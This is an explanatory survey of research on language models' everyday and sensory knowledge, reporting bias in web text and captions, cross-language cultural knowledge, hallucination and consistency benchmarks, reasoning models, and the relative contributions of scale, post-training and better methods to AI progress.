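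Images made little difference for a wider range of sensory knowledge. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. One question is whether frying or steaming fish is louder, and another is whether your elbows are above or below your hips when your hands are behind your back. The questions contain no pictures, so text-only models can answer them too.

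The researchers compared four text-only models with vision models built from them. The vision models scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. Size made a bigger difference, with the text-only Llama 3.1 scoring 48.5% at 8 billion parameters, 59.7% at 70 billion and 63.5% at 405 billion. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.0%, and people scored 86.0%.

These averages hide a surprising difference between the senses.

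| | Sight | Hearing, touch, taste and smell |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B (text only) | 52.8 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B (with images) | 54.5 | 87.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with images) | 60.0 | 91.6 |
| People | 85.2 | 88.0 |

The models did worst on questions about sight, the one sense that some of them had a version of, and nearly matched or beat people on taste and smell, which none of them had. Lacking a sense therefore doesn't explain their failures. The hardest visual questions required imagining a shape being turned, cut or folded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, answered that the bottom half of a 3 opens upwards, when it opens to the left. The models mainly lacked an ability to reason about space, rather than sensory facts. Most of them date from 2024 or earlier, so newer reasoning models may do better.

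Training on relevant text could narrow the gap. After Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on some of their questions, its score on the rest rose from 58.2% to 79.3%, though part of the gain may have come from learning how the questions were written. It still scored 67% on the three most spatial kinds of question, compared with 91% for people. The same training did not significantly improve the Qwen2 models.

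Other evidence suggests that text-only models are still relatively weak in sensory knowledge. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers asked such models to rate words on various qualities. The models' ratings matched people's most closely on qualities unrelated to the senses or movement.

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied what kind of text prepares a language model to interpret images. They trained models on text alone, then connected each one to an image-processing network and trained it fairly briefly on images. Larger models, and those trained on more text, generally became better at answering questions about images. A little text describing how things look helped, but adding more soon stopped helping. Text with a lot of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, kept helping until it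 made up about three quarters of the mixture. The differences were small, and in a later search the best and worst mixtures were only two points apart. Still, the results give little reason to think that a shortage of visual description limits models.

### Captions leave out the obvious too

Adding images may help less than expected because their captions have the same bias. Someone who posts a photo from a match is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it or say where they are standing. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched the captions in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion images from the web. They estimated that 1.7% of the captions counted something, 0.2% described what came before or after, 0.1% described the position of one thing relative to another, and 0.1% mentioned something absent from the picture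 or untrue of it.

The researchers then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, that varied in size and number of training images. Each model had to choose the right caption for a picture. Extra scale improved counting, the most common of the four skills in the captions, but made almost no difference to the other three. In the main comparison, no model trained on the English captions scored above 31% on position, where guessing would give 25%. On negation they scored about 12%, well below chance, because they tended to ignore the word "not" and pick a caption that named something visible.

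Different training data seems to have helped much more. Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, scored 98% on position, so a model evidently does not need to be enormous to learn about position from pictures. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on position and 97% on before and after, but only 65% on negation. People got everything right. The developers of these models have not published their full training data, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

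Kamath and colleagues also showed that people can easily supply what they usually omit. They had people caption 100 photos using the instructions from COCO, a standard dataset. Only 2% of the captions contained a negation, and 2% described what came before or after. When the instructions explicitly asked for these things, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. The researchers then trained a 13-billion-parameter model further on data in which 39% of the examples involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary data. Collecting more captions with the original instructions would not have had this effect, because people would have kept leaving out the same things.

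All these experiments used still images, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would learn more from video or from acting in the world. A video could show a thousand dropped glasses without anyone describing them. Gordon and Van Durme suggested in 2013 that programs could learn about blinking and breathing from video, and Yang and colleagues list video, touch sensors and practice in simulated environments as things to try next.

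### People disagree about what is obvious

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) question whether everyone shares a body of commonsense knowledge that models could learn. They cite reviews of commonsense tests in which up to a quarter of the official answers changed when other people relabelled the questions.

Their own study used 4,407 short statements, from "A grain of sand is very small" to "Eighty percent of success is showing up". They recruited 2,046 people online, and each person rated 50 statements, so each statement got about 23 ratings. Participants said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would. Of the 21 people who rated the statement about showing up, 12 agreed with it, and a conventional test would have to mark the other nine wrong.

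Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the same two questions and scored the answers in two ways. The first treats each model as a single respondent and measures how often it agrees with the human majority and how often it correctly predicts the majority's opinion. The model's overall score is the geometric mean of these two percentages (the square root of their product), so it has to do well on both to score high. The researchers scored each person in the same way, and compared a model with that person only on the 50 statements the person had rated.

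By this measure, 25 of the 35 models did worse than the median person. The best was Mixtral-8x22B, an open model with 141 billion parameters, which beat 64.5% of the participants. Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model about a sixteenth the size of Falcon-180B, scored 80.4%, almost the same as the best version of GPT-4 (80.6%). Within model families, a tenfold increase in size went with an average gain of 8.6 points, but the estimate is imprecise (3.4 to 13.4 points) and there were exceptions. For example, the smallest Llama 2 model beat 33% of people, while the largest beat only 7%.

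A low score does not always show poor judgement. Claude 3 Opus lost credit for disagreeing with the claim that eighty percent of success is showing up, even though it correctly predicted that most people would agree. Nearly all the models scored higher on statements about facts or the physical world than on opinions and figures of speech, so the result is a better guide to how conventional a model's opinions are than to its knowledge of basic physical facts, such as that glasses break. Many of the models were also at least two years old by late 2026.

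The other method treats a model as a whole population. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the researchers count this as 90% of an imaginary group agreeing. They then score each statement, rather than each respondent, by taking the geometric mean of two percentages, the majority's margin over the minority and the share of the group that correctly predicts the majority view. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed with "Experience is imperative to run a country", a margin of 73%, and 95% correctly expected most others to agree, so the statement scored 83%. In the population simulated by GPT-3.5, 95% agreed, a margin of 90%, but only 40% expected most others to agree, so it scored 60%.

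If a model represented people well, the statements that scored high among people would also score high in its imaginary population. The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.41 to 0.43. When Nguyen and colleagues split the participants into random halves, the two halves' scores correlated at 0.60. Part of the disagreement between the halves was chance, because only about 11 people in each half rated any given statement. The models' correlations are with the full group's scores, which are less noisy, so a model that matched people perfectly should have done better than 0.60, and the best models' shortfall is larger than the gap between 0.43 and 0.60.

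Size helped in some model families but not in others. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.43 between the smallest and largest Falcon models, but fell from 0.33 for GPT-3.5 to 0.13 for GPT-4o. The researchers think post-training is a likely reason, because it rewards a model for settling on one answer and pushes its probabilities towards 0 or 1. This is useful for factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, but when people disagree about a claim, it removes information about the disagreement that a model trained only to predict text may have learned.

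### Everyday knowledge in other languages

The statements in that study were in English, and the majority view of them could have been different in another community. *Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote it, mostly by hand. One part has 100 two-option questions in each of 136 varieties, and about 60% of these questions involve local food, customs or other cultural features. The other part has 103 more general questions with four options each, translated into 131 varieties. Native speakers checked the translations.

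Even the general questions contained assumptions from English. The researchers dropped one about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. The translator for Urhobo, a Nigerian language, had to borrow words for blue and yellow because the language has terms only for red, white and black. A colour test with eleven answers, like the one Paik and colleagues used, would not work in Urhobo.

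In 125 of the 131 language varieties, at least one model got 90% or more of the translated questions right. But in Ekpeye, also spoken in Nigeria, the best score was 33%, hardly better than guessing. Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in the study, averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in those of Sub-Saharan Africa. Frequency in training text probably explains much of the difference between languages, as it does for facts.

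A model can use a language well but lack knowledge of how its speakers live. In Lingala, a language of Central Africa, the best model scored 92% on the translated questions and 72% on those written by Lingala speakers. The translated questions have four options and the local ones only two, so guessing raises the local score more. If the model guessed whenever it lacked the answer, it had the answer to about 89% of the translated questions but only 44% of the local ones. Scores fell similarly in Plateau Malagasy. But the local questions varied in difficulty between languages, and in Isoko the best score was higher on them than on the translated ones.

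These gaps reflect another form of reporting bias. Much of what a community takes for granted is missing from the web, either because its members have no need to write it down or because few of them write online in their own language. When researchers had language models draft questions for the test, the drafts were often generic or wrong, and one group kept only 14.6% of its drafts.

Larger models narrow the gap only partly. Among open models with 300 million to 120 billion parameters, average scores on *Global PIQA* rose steadily with size until about 30 to 40 billion, then began to level off. Some proprietary systems averaged over 90%, but their developers do not publish model sizes, so the lead could come from more parameters, more text in more languages or better post-training. Even the best proprietary system scored 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best.

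## Whether larger models are also more reliable

Most test scores come from one attempt at each question, so they don't show whether the model would be right again. They also usually treat a false answer the same as an admission of ignorance. Larger models recall more facts and do better on single-attempt tests of common sense, but they could still make confident mistakes or give a wrong answer to a question they previously answered correctly.

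### Separating ignorance from false answers

A hallucination is a confident false answer given when the model could have said it did not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge and hallucination separately. The researchers, working for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, used 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Most are hard enough that only a specialist would know the answer. One asks for the heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, to one decimal place. The models had no documents or search tools, and the researchers told them it was better not to answer than to answer wrongly.

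An automated grader counted the correct answers (c), partly correct answers (p), incorrect answers (i) and abstentions (a). Three measures follow from these counts:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a false answer, counting only the questions it did not get right. The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero.

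The table shows four of the models from November 2025. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, so they are approximate.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong answers, as % of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 48 | 31 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | 49 | −10 |

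GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave many more false answers. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index. A program that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. This is a weakness of the index, though no real model came close to refusing every question.

### Larger models know more but may still guess

Among models with published sizes, the larger ones answered these questions most accurately, according to Artificial Analysis' announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Grok 4, which had the highest accuracy of all, has 3 trillion parameters according to Elon Musk, whose company built it. Accuracy also rose with size on Li's test of obscure facts.

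Hallucination rates did not fall in the same way. Llama 3.1 405B had a better index than larger models in the Kimi K2 family, because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, but Haiku is its small, cheap line and Opus was its largest at the time. Opus gave more than twice as many correct answers as Haiku, but also more wrong ones, because it attempted many questions that Haiku declined.

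Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose a small model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and gives false answers to 30 of the other 60, for a hallucination rate of 50%. A larger model answers 70 correctly and gives false answers to 18 of the other 30, for a rate of 60%. The larger model has the higher rate but gives fewer false answers. The questions it still can't answer are also the hardest ones, where recall may be harder to distinguish from guessing. A higher hallucination rate therefore doesn't always mean that a model is less reliable overall. However, Opus, the larger model, had both a higher rate and more wrong answers in total than Haiku.

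Scores have improved a great deal since then. The best accuracy rose from 39% in November 2025 to 57% when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis's ranking. On the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the best accuracy, 68%. The best index has risen from 4.8 to 54, scored by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) made the new version harder by removing the questions that most models could answer, along with those it had made public. Most models score lower on it than on the old version, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

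Of the two leaders, Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it also gives nearly five times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Fable has an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46, so it must answer about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is more than two thirds of those it doesn't get right. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its index imply that it is right about 59% of the time and wrong about 5% of the time. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its index is below the top three, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%.

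A model's general ability does not predict its reliability well either. Jackson and colleagues found that some models with strong scores in mathematics, science and programming did badly on their index because they guessed so often. The best model also depended on the subject. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

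### Facts that appear once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for why scale alone might never remove such errors. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

Suppose that one in five mentions of a birthday in the training text is the only mention of that person's birthday. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work implies that the next mention has about a one-in-five chance of concerning someone whose birthday has not yet appeared. A model cannot know that birthday, so if it names a date, it will almost always be wrong. A base model asked about people in proportion to how often text mentions them should therefore get at least about 20% of the birthdays wrong.

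The bound depends on the training text, not on the number of parameters. A larger model can remember more of the facts in that text, but not facts that are missing from it. More text helps because some facts that had appeared once will appear again, but it also introduces new people who are mentioned only once. If facts follow the power law of the quantization model, with α at 0.34, ten times as much text would reduce the share of facts that appear only once by about 44%, which is a real but slow improvement for that much more text.

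The argument applies only when the model gives an answer. A program that looks up birthdays in a list and says "I don't know" when a name is missing would never hallucinate, however short the list. Base models seldom say they don't know, because they imitate text, and people who write about someone's birthday usually know it. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, which probably explains why Claude Sonnet 4 refused so many more of Li's questions than its predecessor did.

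Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, a model without information about someone's birthday scores better on average by guessing a date than by abstaining, since the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. A developer who trains models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

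The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses t points, a model with probability q of being right scores q − t(1 − q) on average by answering. This is positive only when q exceeds t / (1 + t). With no penalty, any guess is worthwhile. The AA-Omniscience index uses a penalty of 1, so a model gains by answering only when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 9 would raise the threshold to 90%, which might suit a test of medical advice.

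The claim about facts seen once follows mathematically from its assumptions. The claim about grading is a proposed explanation and is harder to prove, because developers have other reasons to want a model that always answers. For example, users may prefer one. But the scores show that hallucination depends partly on training. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy but very different hallucination rates, which a difference in knowledge can't explain.

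### Recall without search

*SimpleQA Verified* is another test of facts that models must answer from memory. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built it by cleaning up SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. Some of the original 4,326 questions had wrong answers, and 119 asked when towns in Colombia were founded. The researchers removed near-duplicates, corrected answers and balanced the topics, then kept the 1,000 hardest questions. One asks for the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, and another asks how many games a basketball player appeared in during one college season.

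The best model in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6. The score is an F1, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions the model got right and the percentage of attempted questions it got right. A model therefore scores higher if it abstains from a question than if it answers wrongly, but this incentive to abstain is weak. With n questions, c right answers and m attempts, the score is 2c / (n + m), so one more guess raises it on average if the chance of being right is above half the current score. At 55.6, a model gains on average from a guess with only a 28% chance of being right, while the same guess would on average lower its score on the AA-Omniscience index.

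Haas and colleagues designed the test for models without search. Each original question came with at least two web pages that gave the answer, so a model with a search tool would mostly have to find and read a page. Many people now use models with search, which makes failures of memory less harmful. Kandpal and colleagues found that models could understand a rare fact when given the relevant passage.

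Stored knowledge is still useful when a model can search. In an example from Artificial Analysis, a model is asked about "MCP", programmers' abbreviation for Model Context Protocol. If it doesn't recognise the abbreviation, it may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. The model also has to identify when it needs to search, which requires the same judgement as abstaining.

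### Right once and right every time

Mistakes on everyday questions bear more directly on common sense than mistakes on obscure facts, and they are more surprising because people find obscure facts hard too. The best models now score about as well on everyday questions as people do on average. SimpleBench has over 200 questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7% on it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The test's makers have since crossed out their statement that people do better than every model.

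But two models with the same average accuracy can differ in how consistently they answer each question. Suppose both are right on 97% of tries. If the first model's mistakes are independent of each other and equally likely on every question, its chance of answering a given question correctly four times in a row is 0.97⁴, or 89%. If the second model always gets the same 97% of questions right and the other 3% wrong, it will answer 97% of them correctly four times in a row. Only repeated tries can reveal this difference, which grows with the number of tries. Over 16 tries, the first model would answer only 61% of questions correctly every time, while the second would still answer 97% correctly every time.

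*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reported such a test from Google DeepMind. The test has 544 short prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original prompt and three close variants that differ in wording, objects or layout. In one prompt, the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. In another, it must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

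A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models had no search tools and could not run code. The table shows the published scores for some of the 18 models, with a dash where a figure is missing.

| Model | Right on a single try (%) | Families with every answer right (%) |
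|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 73.7 |
| Weakest of the 18 | – | 18.6 |

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. All five scored 100% under a more lenient rule that required only one success in repeated tries. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) gives a range of 99.3% to 100% for the top twelve models under this lenient rule. The weakest model passed fewer than one family in five under the strict rule, but scored at least 98.5% under the lenient one.

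Kelly and colleagues take this to mean that models often have an ability without using it consistently. That seems right for the best models, but the lenient measure probably overstates what weaker ones can do, because many of the questions have only a few plausible answers. A model that guesses among four possible numbers of coffee mugs has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four tries.

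Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes came from a few families of questions. If each answer had independently had a 97.8% chance of being right, the model would have passed about 70% of families, since 0.978¹⁶ is 0.70, but it passed 92.4%. It failed about ten of the 136, and if all its errors fell in those ten, it was wrong on about 29% of its tries there. It answered the great majority of easy questions correctly every time but was erratic on a few, and a user can't easily tell in advance which ones.

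### Whether the larger model of a pair does better

The simplest way to test whether larger models are more consistent would be to compare models of different sizes from the same developer, trained on the same text with the same methods. Outside researchers can't do this with the leading commercial models because the developers keep the sizes secret. Prices and speeds are the best available clues to size, but they are rough.

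Of Google's two models, the smaller one seems to be more reliable. Neon came third on the strict measure of Humanity's First Exam, ahead of Carbon, which is Google's flagship and probably the larger model. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Carbon's normal price per token is a third higher than Neon's, and it produces text at about half the speed. Neon is newer, so better training may have made up for its smaller size. With only 136 families, a score near 80% has a margin of error of up to about 7 points either way, so the difference between the two may partly be chance.

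OpenAI's results suggest the opposite, as its top model, Astra, beat Sol. The difference on single tries was half a point. Across companies, higher general ability did not always mean greater consistency. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability, ahead of both Astra and Neon, but it passed 18.7 percentage points fewer families than Astra on Humanity's First Exam. Carbon leads on AA-Omniscience, but a model that is good at withholding facts it is unsure of can be less good at tasks such as counting mugs.

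Weaker models tend to be less consistent, even if the order at the top is irregular. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) found the same on much harder material, 161 questions about scientific images. When the company ran each question three times, many models solved similar numbers of questions at least once, but the top scorers were far more likely to solve a question on all three tries. Carbon solved the most questions on all three, 103. If size improves a model's general ability, it probably improves consistency too, though a buyer can't infer from this which of two strong models will be more consistent.

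*Com²* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested several families of open models, whose sizes are known, on everyday chains of cause and effect, with one answer per question. Scores rose sharply with size among very small models but little after that. Llama models scored 30.3% at 1 billion parameters, 50.1% at 3 billion and 55.8% at 8 billion. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 56.9% at 7 billion, 57.0% at 14 billion and 57.8% at 32 billion.

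Some of the hardest questions in *Com²* add a sudden event that sends a story in an unusual direction. On these, the three Qwen2.5 models scored 32.8%, 31.8% and 33.8% in order of size, so the largest, more than four times the size of the smallest, did one point better. People answered 92% of the main set correctly, but they had diagrams of the causes and effects to help them. GPT-4o mini wrote many of the questions and their official answers, treating the most likely outcome as correct, so some of the model answers marked wrong may be reasonable.

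### How far the exam reflects common sense

Humanity's First Exam makes models look worse than they would on a random sample of everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new prompts and kept only those on which at least one of five models failed at least once in four tries. They also required that the failures look absurd. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4% therefore does not mean that it fails on one in thirteen of the simple things people ask it.

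The selection may also have favoured some developers. Of the five models used to choose the prompts, one came from OpenAI and four came from Google and Anthropic, so the exam could contain more of the weak spots of those last two companies' models. The models tested in November were newer than those five, which should weaken this effect but may not remove it.

People also make mistakes on these prompts. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to get each original prompt right, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single try, which is lower than the best models' average. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. But human mistakes probably cluster as well, and a careful person might correct a slip when asked again. Still, a model can fail the strict rule while making fewer mistakes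 than a person.

The more important limit here is that only 16 of the 544 prompts, in four families, test common sense and physical reasoning. Failing one family would lower a score on this part by 25 points, so readers could conclude very little from it. Another eight prompts test cause and effect. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the prompts include an image and that 73% of all the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% and miscounting objects for 23%.

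A model that miscounts steaming mugs may still have learned that hot coffee steams. The error is in visual perception, and it resembles the weakness at spatial questions that Yang and colleagues found in earlier models. So the exam is good evidence that leading models can be unreliable at tasks people find easy, but weak evidence about whether they apply everyday knowledge reliably. A version with several hundred families of commonsense questions, each with reworded variants, would test that directly. Scores dropped when Gevers and colleagues reworded WinoGrande, which suggests that such a test might find similar drops in older models.

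### What longer reasoning adds

Developers can also try to make a model more reliable without making it larger, by letting it reason longer before it answers. This plausibly helps with tasks that have several steps. For example, a model asked to name the third letter of each word can write the words out, count along them and check the result. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning raised scores on text and symbolic tasks, but the gains on visual tasks were far smaller. If a model has misread a picture, further reasoning may start from the same misreading.

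More effort can coincide with a lower score. On questions about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis measured 33.4% for Gemini 4 Neon at its "high" setting and 28.0% at the next setting up. On the scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% and 59%).

The results of *Com²* are mixed too. Xiong and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions further trained to reason at length. The main set consists of everyday chains of events, and the hard set is based on detective stories.

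| Ordinary model | Reasoning version | Main set (%) | Hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | Marco-o1 | 58.1 → 52.1 | 54.7 → 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-O1 | 58.0 → 50.3 | 53.6 → 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-distilled | 58.0 → 54.7 | 53.6 → 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | QwQ-32B | 60.7 → 56.7 | 54.8 → 52.0 |

All four reasoning versions did worse on the everyday chains. Three gained 8 or 9 points on the detective stories, far more than Qwen2.5 gained from added parameters. But nearly all of that improvement came from one kind of question, which required picking every action that could have prevented the crime. Marco-o1 rose from 28% to 63% on these questions and fell on the other two kinds. A single wrong choice reduces the score on such a question to zero, so the improvement may reflect more selective answers as well as better reasoning. All of these models are small or old by the standards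 of late 2026.

Training a model to reason may also teach it a style of reasoning that does not suit ordinary conversation. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 short arguments, including some on which textbook logic and everyday judgement disagree. For example, "2 + 2 is not 5, therefore if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is parked outside" is valid in standard logic, because a conditional with a false first part counts as true, but hardly anyone would accept it in conversation. Conversely, "You may have cake or fruit, therefore you may have cake" sounds fine to most people but is invalid in standard logic.

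The reasoning models were almost perfect when logic and everyday judgement agreed, but tended to follow logic when the two disagreed. On arguments like the one about the blue car, they matched everyday judgement close to 0% of the time. Ordinary models asked to think step by step often did better, including ones built from the same base model as a reasoning version. Both kinds wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the difference probably came from their post-training. Much of the post-training for reasoning models uses mathematics and other problems with checkable answers.

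Ozeki and colleagues then told the models to judge the arguments by plausibility, relevance and common sense. Every model's answers moved closer to everyday judgement, but none matched it fully. Two of OpenAI's open models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, still followed logic about as often as everyday judgement, so the sixfold increase in size made little difference.

The study may overstate how much common sense the models lack. The question was whether a conclusion "follows", and a person who has taken a logic course might give the same answers as the models. Experts in logic, rather than a sample of the public, chose the arguments that best represented each pattern. A model that accepts the argument about the blue car has misjudged what kind of answer is wanted, but may still know everything relevant about cars. Either way, someone who asks it an everyday question gets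 a wrong answer.

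## How much of the progress came from scale, and what more scale would add

GPT-3 answered 43.9% of MMLU's exam questions correctly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025 that did substantially better. The two models were trained with about the same amount of compute, so more compute can't explain the difference. Most comparisons between old and new models are harder to interpret because developers have changed at least seven things since 2020, usually several at once.

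| Ingredient | What changed | In the scaling laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | From 175 billion in GPT-3 to over a trillion in some open models | Yes |
| Quantity of text | From about 300 billion tokens to 15 trillion or more | Yes |
| Quality of text | Better filtering, and some text written by models | No |
| Training methods | Better network designs and training settings | No |
| Post-training | Rewards for right answers to checkable problems | No |
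| Reasoning at test time | Long working before the answer | No |
| Search tools | Looking facts up instead of recalling them | No |

Nobody has tested whether scale alone could have produced the models of 2026, which would mean training a model with GPT-3's methods but more parameters and more text. The evidence comes instead from cases where some factors stayed the same while others changed.

### Gains that the loss does not show

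Post-training is the easiest ingredient to isolate, because it comes after the stage that determines a base model's loss. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of OpenAI's base models. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The table shows some figures from this exchange, taken from a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is an index of overall ability.

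| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below o1 and the other reasoning model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

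Recall of facts followed the loss more closely. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported 62.5% for GPT-4.5 and 49% for o3, although o3 was stronger overall. This fits the earlier evidence that models learn facts mainly in pretraining, while later training improves problem solving.

The timing of recent progress also points to post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's own index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed in November 2026 that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger suggests that both companies got the same one-off boost from large-scale reasoning training, at different times.

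Pachocki accepts that developers use many methods, but argues that most of them only harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of text. The table doesn't refute this. Reward-based training can only reinforce right answers that a model already produces some of the time, so a better base model gives it more right answers to reinforce. Kaplan agrees that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that this forecast leaves out everything the model learns afterwards.

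Pretraining has not stalled either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the prediction loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence against the common belief that pretraining had run its course. But larger models, better text and better methods all lower the loss, and the curve does not show how much each contributed. A model that predicts OpenAI's code better also may not have learned more about everyday things such as freezers and wet floors.

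### Putting numbers on the credit

Researchers usually measure an improvement in methods by the compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same loss or test score with a tenth of the compute, it has an efficiency gain of 10. Multiplying this gain by the compute actually used gives the "effective compute", which is how much the old method would have needed for the same result.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts models and tests on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. Combining these scores with estimates of training compute shows how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much came from better software, which here includes better data. According to Epoch AI's summary, the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year.

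The training compute of notable models has grown by about 4.1 times a year. With a sixfold yearly efficiency gain from better software, effective compute grows about 25-fold a year, and software accounts for 56% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. This share is very uncertain because published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain run from 1.1 to 300, according to Epoch AI's review. The review's best guess is 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, which would put software's share between 33% and 73%. Estimates vary partly because the calculations often assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. A few unusual models can also distort the result. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60, but according to a reply, the figure depends on including models such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used a lot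 of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

A more basic difficulty is that some methods save a larger share of compute when a developer uses more of it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, and undid one later improvement at a time. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of 2, and their savings overlapped. Together with the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design, they cut compute by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

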